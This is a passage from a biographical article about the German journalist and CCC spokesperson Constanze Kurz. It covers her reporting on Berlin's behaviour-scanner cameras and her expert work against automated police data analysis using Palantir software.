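In August 2014 the Evangelische Akademie Tutzing, a Protestant conference centre in Bavaria, announced that Kurz would receive its Tolerance Prize in the category of civil courage. The main prize went to the former federal president Christian Wulff for promoting dialogue with Islam. In the announcement, *Toleranz-Preis für Christian Wulff und Constanze Kurz* (2014), the academy's director, Udo Hahn, praised her as an "uncomfortable" voice of warning on data protection and security. He said her academic and journalistic work set out ethical and legal standards for how politicians, society and individuals should respond to digitalisation.

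The award carried no money and came from an establishment that the club had often annoyed. Günther Beckstein, a former interior minister and premier of Bavaria, chaired the jury. Earlier winners of the main prize included Wolfgang Schäuble, whose fingerprint the club had copied from a glass in 2008. For the ceremony on 30 October 2014, the academy chose Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger to give the speech in Kurz's honour. She was a former federal justice minister and one of the complainants in the data retention case.

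## netzpolitik.org and automated surveillance, 2015–2026

Kurz joined the writing team of netzpolitik.org in February 2015, a few months after her last university post ended. The date comes from *#rp23 keynote speaker Constanze Kurz* (2023), a profile by re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Netzpolitik.org is funded by donations and has no advertising, paywall or tracking, according to the appeal above *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* (2026), an article by her colleague Martin Schwarzbeck.

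Kurz writes news reports and conducts interviews for netzpolitik.org, often about the powers of the police and intelligence services. The site published two pieces under her name in September 2026, and the programme for her keynote of 30 October, *Jetzt einsatzbereit* (2026), describes her as a journalist who writes for it regularly. London Speaker Bureau describes her as a permanent member of the team, but the October programme doesn't specify whether she is on the staff or freelance.

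### Police laws, "Cyberwar" and Snowden

At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2018, Kurz and Marie Bröckling gave a talk on new police laws. The federal interior minister, Horst Seehofer, and the state interior ministers were extending police powers and planning a model law for the whole country. According to the talk's announcement, the ministers had provoked the largest protests against surveillance in years. Three days later, Kurz spoke with Ingo Dachwitz about how political campaigns could use Facebook's advertising tools to target and mislead voters.

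That year she and Rieger also published their third popular book, *Cyberwar – die Gefahr aus dem Netz* (the danger from the net). According to its subtitle, the book explains who threatens us and how we can defend ourselves.

The subject came up again in October 2026, when the federal government was planning to let the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police "hack back", or break into attackers' systems. The club opposed the bill in *CCC warnt vor Gesetz zur Schwächung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), whose title calls it a law to weaken cybersecurity. An agency that wants to break into computers has a reason to leave security holes open, and criminals can use the same holes. The warning is a club text, but Kurz also listed the hackback plans as a subject of her October keynote.

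In 2023, Kurz gave a keynote at re:publica to mark ten years since Edward Snowden's revelations. Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence agency NSA, had revealed how widely the NSA and its British partner GCHQ were spying on communications. Kurz reviewed the revelations and asked what had since happened to the data the agencies stored, including the German services' data.

### How a behaviour scanner raises an alert

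Most of her recent work is about software that evaluates people automatically. One example is the behaviour scanner, which analyses camera footage and alerts the police when someone's movements match a pattern defined as conspicuous. Berlin's parliament legalised its use in December 2025, in a police law reform that also covered automated data analysis, as the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)* explains.

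Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*, set out how it works:

1. The software lays a stick figure over each person in the picture and describes the figure's pose and movements in numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with examples from its training data and examines the rest of the picture for context.
3. If it calculates a high enough probability that the scene matters to the police, a monitor in the control room switches on.
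4. An officer looks at the scene and decides whether to ignore it or, for instance, send a patrol.

The police in Mannheim have used such software since 2018. It distinguishes 15 kinds of behaviour, including punching, kicking and strangling, but also hugging, dancing and cycling, because it has to tell harmless movements from violent ones. Berlin has no such list of behaviours, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which movements the software there looks for.

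The software can misread a scene because a camera turns three dimensions into a flat picture, people in a crowd hide one another, and rain or backlight obscures them further. Even a perfect picture would not show what someone intends. Matthias Marx of the CCC told a committee of Berlin's parliament in June 2026 that software can hardly distinguish a person running for a bus from one running away. At the same hearing, recorded in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026), the social scientist Philipp Knopp said police officers in Hamburg had told his research team about false alarms there. The system had mistaken hugs for strangling. It had also reacted to children kicking footballs, people with prams, and people lying on the ground, including many who were homeless.

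On 17 October 2026, Kurz gave a talk called *Anonymität 404* at a congress of Jugend hackt, a programme for young people interested in coding. The talk was about what happens when ordinary people set off these systems, and its announcement named two triggers, "aimless wandering" and "repeated appearance".

Aimlessness is hard to detect because it depends on what a person has in mind. Software can only measure outward signs, such as how long someone stays in an area or how often they change direction. A woman waiting for a late friend might produce much the same measurements as a burglar studying the building.

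Detecting repeated appearances raises a different problem, because the software must recognise that the person now on camera is the one it recorded an hour ago. It might do this from a red coat and a rucksack, without using the person's name or face, but that still requires more than an anonymous stick figure. A postman would also fit the pattern every day.

Both triggers come from the tender for guarding public buildings, according to *Surveillance in Berlin*, a report by the German technology news site heise online. At crime hotspots such as Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in the Kreuzberg district, the police mainly want to detect violence and people who have fallen. The announcement of Kurz's talk does not make this distinction.

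### Her reporting on the Berlin project

Kurz had examined the plans for public buildings in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*, published on 7 September 2026. Her source was a technical specification from the Berlin police. Attackers had broken into the city administration's computers in August and published almost one and a half million files, including the specification.

The system must raise an alert if someone leaves an object larger than 30 centimetres lying around for more than 30 seconds. A tourist who put down a rucksack and walked off to take photographs could easily trigger one. The system must also detect damage to fences and gates. The police wanted to connect mobile cameras, and possibly drones, under the same alert rules. Kurz expected this to make new demands on the software, because a movement looks different from above or from a moving camera.

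She also reported that the police had not asked for face recognition or for software that keeps learning by itself, and that an officer would review every alert. The specification still included the parliament building, although the interior senator, Iris Spranger, had told the committee in June that she had withdrawn that site. Kurz's next article gave the newer list of sites, with the Jewish Museum alongside the city hall and the interior department.

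That article, *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“* ("The possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing", 2026), was an interview with Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp. Kamp criticised the project but was sceptical about making her own authority responsible for compulsory checks of the technology. In her introduction, Kurz put the cost for Kottbusser Tor alone at 1,888,000 euros, plus 349,000 euros a year in running costs. The IT company Adesso had won the contract, with software from its partner Staige.

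Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* that permanent monitoring of the square began in late October with 30 cameras. The future of the monitoring was uncertain because Die Linke had won the most votes in the September state election and wanted to remove the cameras. The SPD, Die Linke's likely coalition partner, had helped introduce them.

### Trial results and the case for the cameras

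The authorities' main argument is about staff. Guarding buildings ties up around 400 fully trained officers in Berlin, which the police president, Barbara Slowik, considers unsustainable. Burkard Dregger, a CDU member of the state parliament, described a demonstration of the software in Stuttgart in which a man drew a machete and ran through a crowd. The software guided officers on the square to the man, and they disarmed him within 60 seconds. Marx replied that a staged scene with clear movements does not show how the software would perform on an ordinary day.

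Markus Müller, who spoke for the Fraunhofer researchers behind the Mannheim system, conceded that it cannot prevent the first punch. He hopes it can bring a patrol within a minute or two, before a fight becomes a killing. He also thinks it protects privacy better than conventional cameras, because software can separate the few relevant scenes from everyone's daily business. He said that in surveys in Mannheim, about 84 or 85 percent of people approved of the system.

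Kurz wrote in her September article that the public still did not know how successful the Mannheim project was or how many errors its officers had to deal with. The Hamburg police, who tested the same system, have provided some figures. Marx told the committee that it produced about 1,400 alerts over three months, 11 of which were relevant to the police. Knopp said that the police had detected only one suspected crime, but that they did not consider their own data very valid.

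That averages about 15 alerts a day, which an officer could probably check without much trouble. The result counts against the claim that the software reliably recognises danger, and less strongly against the claim that it saves staff time. The figures also leave out any fights the software missed.

Berlin set a much stricter target for its public buildings, allowing at most 25 percent of alerts to be false. Marx applied that target to Alexanderplatz, assuming at least 100,000 passers-by and between 100 and 1,000 real incidents a day. If the software caught all of 100 incidents, it could raise only about 33 false alarms, or one for roughly every 3,000 harmless scenes. Marx said that no current research based on real footage achieved that accuracy. Berlin has a different supplier from Hamburg, so its results could be better, but they would have to be far better to meet the target.

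Supporters also stress that a person always makes the decision. Müller compared the software to a colleague who taps an officer on the shoulder. Kurz disputed this kind of reassurance in evidence on police databases that she wrote with Marx and Stefan Leibfarth. They argued that people question a machine's results less than a colleague's, a tendency known as automation bias. The Hamburg figures suggest that officers do recognise many false alarms, but do not show whether this happens before or after they send a patrol.

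### Automated police data analysis

Kurz has been more deeply involved in the dispute over automated police data analysis, which joins separate police databases and searches them for links between people, places and events. For example, a woman might report a burglary and leave her phone number. Months later, the police seize a suspect's phone and find her number in it, because she once sold him a bicycle. An officer who searches for the suspect may then see her listed as one of his contacts. Kurz and Rieger described similar chains of contacts in their 2009 analysis of traffic data, but the police software can combine such records with case files and seized evidence.

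On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. The judges accepted that the police may analyse data in this way, but treated it as a serious intrusion in its own right because it can produce new knowledge about people. The police may use it only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as someone's life, unless the law tightly restricts the data and methods. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a Berlin organisation that had supported the complaints, regards the ruling as a precedent for the whole country.

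Re:publica's 2023 profile and her ethics casebook both list Kurz as a technical expert for the court in proceedings on "Big Data in the police". This almost certainly refers to the Hesse and Hamburg case, which the court decided three months before the profile appeared. Neither source describes her evidence, so her influence on the ruling is unknown.

Hesse revised its law and in December 2024 lifted restrictions on the use of AI. The revised law is now before the court as well. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx submitted the club's 15-page *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) on 27 March 2026. Hesse uses HessenDATA, a version of the Gotham software from the American company Palantir. According to Kurz and colleagues, the software builds a new database from the existing ones and analyses it again whenever something changes,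 so everyone in the database is affected even before an officer enters a name.

They object mainly that the law leaves the important choices to the software's supplier. It doesn't specify which links count as relevant, how much weight each receives or how strong a match must be, so two very different programs could both comply with it. An update can also change how the program works. The law requires the police to log who used the system, but not what the software did with the data. In Bavaria, a Fraunhofer institute inspected Palantir's program for 430,000 euros, but it examined only one version and did not measure how often the program produced false hits.

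Kurz and colleagues also doubted that the 2023 ruling had changed much in practice. Citing research by the broadcasters NDR and WDR, they wrote that Hesse had hidden some results from its 2,000 users but that the software still processed the same data. They were especially concerned about psychiatric patients, because hospitals must report some of them to the police before discharge and those reports can enter the analysis.

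The same research put use of the system at 15,000 times a year, or about 60 times per working day. Kurz and colleagues concluded that the police use it for everyday work and not just for serious threats. That is plausible, but the total is limited evidence for it, because it averages seven or eight uses a year for each of the 2,000 users and does not show what they were investigating.

The Hessian police's chief digital officer has warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir. Kurz and colleagues took this as confirmation that the police had become dependent on one company. If the law allowed such analysis at all, they wanted it to require independent, open-source software and permit searches only for a specific reason. They thought a European supplier with secret code would create similar problems.

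Kurz has also made the argument outside court. When the GFF and the club filed a complaint against Bavaria's police law in 2025, she called the practice a "Palantir dragnet investigation", DW reported. She said in the GFF announcement that merging data collected for very different purposes was reason enough to keep mass analysis out of everyday police work. At re:publica in 2026, she and the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz gave a keynote on the growing number of "Palantir laws". Görlitz pointed out that witnesses and whistleblowers also end up in police databases, according to heise online's *Police Data Analysis*.

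A bill in Thuringia was meant to allow face recognition, behaviour scanners and automated data analysis all at once. The Chaos Computer Club criticised it on 26 August 2026 in *Polizeigesetz* (2026), which the club published under its own name rather than Kurz's.

### Artificial intelligence in general

Kurz has said little about generative AI or claims that AI could cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the Hesse statement rejects current language models for police analysis because they make errors and their results are hard to reproduce or trace. Better models may fix the errors, but a defendant would still need to know how the police reached a result. The announcement of her October 2026 keynote contrasts the talk about "tech bros" and their "super-intelligences" with the quiet expansion of police and intelligence powers. This is a remark about where people direct their attention, and it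 leaves open whether she thinks the fears of catastrophe are justified.

### Journalist, campaigner and expert witness

Kurz reports on police surveillance, speaks for the Chaos Computer Club, which campaigns against it, and gives evidence to the court that rules on it. In the Bavarian case, the club is helping to bring a complaint about the same kind of software she assessed for the judges in the Hessian case.

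No critic appears to have publicly called this a conflict of interest. The closest objection is her own complaint that the Bundestag commission included lobbyists among its experts. She represents a cause rather than an industry, but she also has a position to defend.

Her roles are at least easy to discover. The Hesse statement has the club's name on its title page, so the judges know whose opinion they are reading. Netzpolitik.org is also open about taking a side, and its appeals ask donors to support "our fight" for fundamental rights. It does publish people who disagree with it. For *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (2026), Rika Baack and Schwarzbeck asked two business owners, a drug user, two social workers and a privacy advocate about the new camera system at Kottbusser Tor, and found that their opinions differed.
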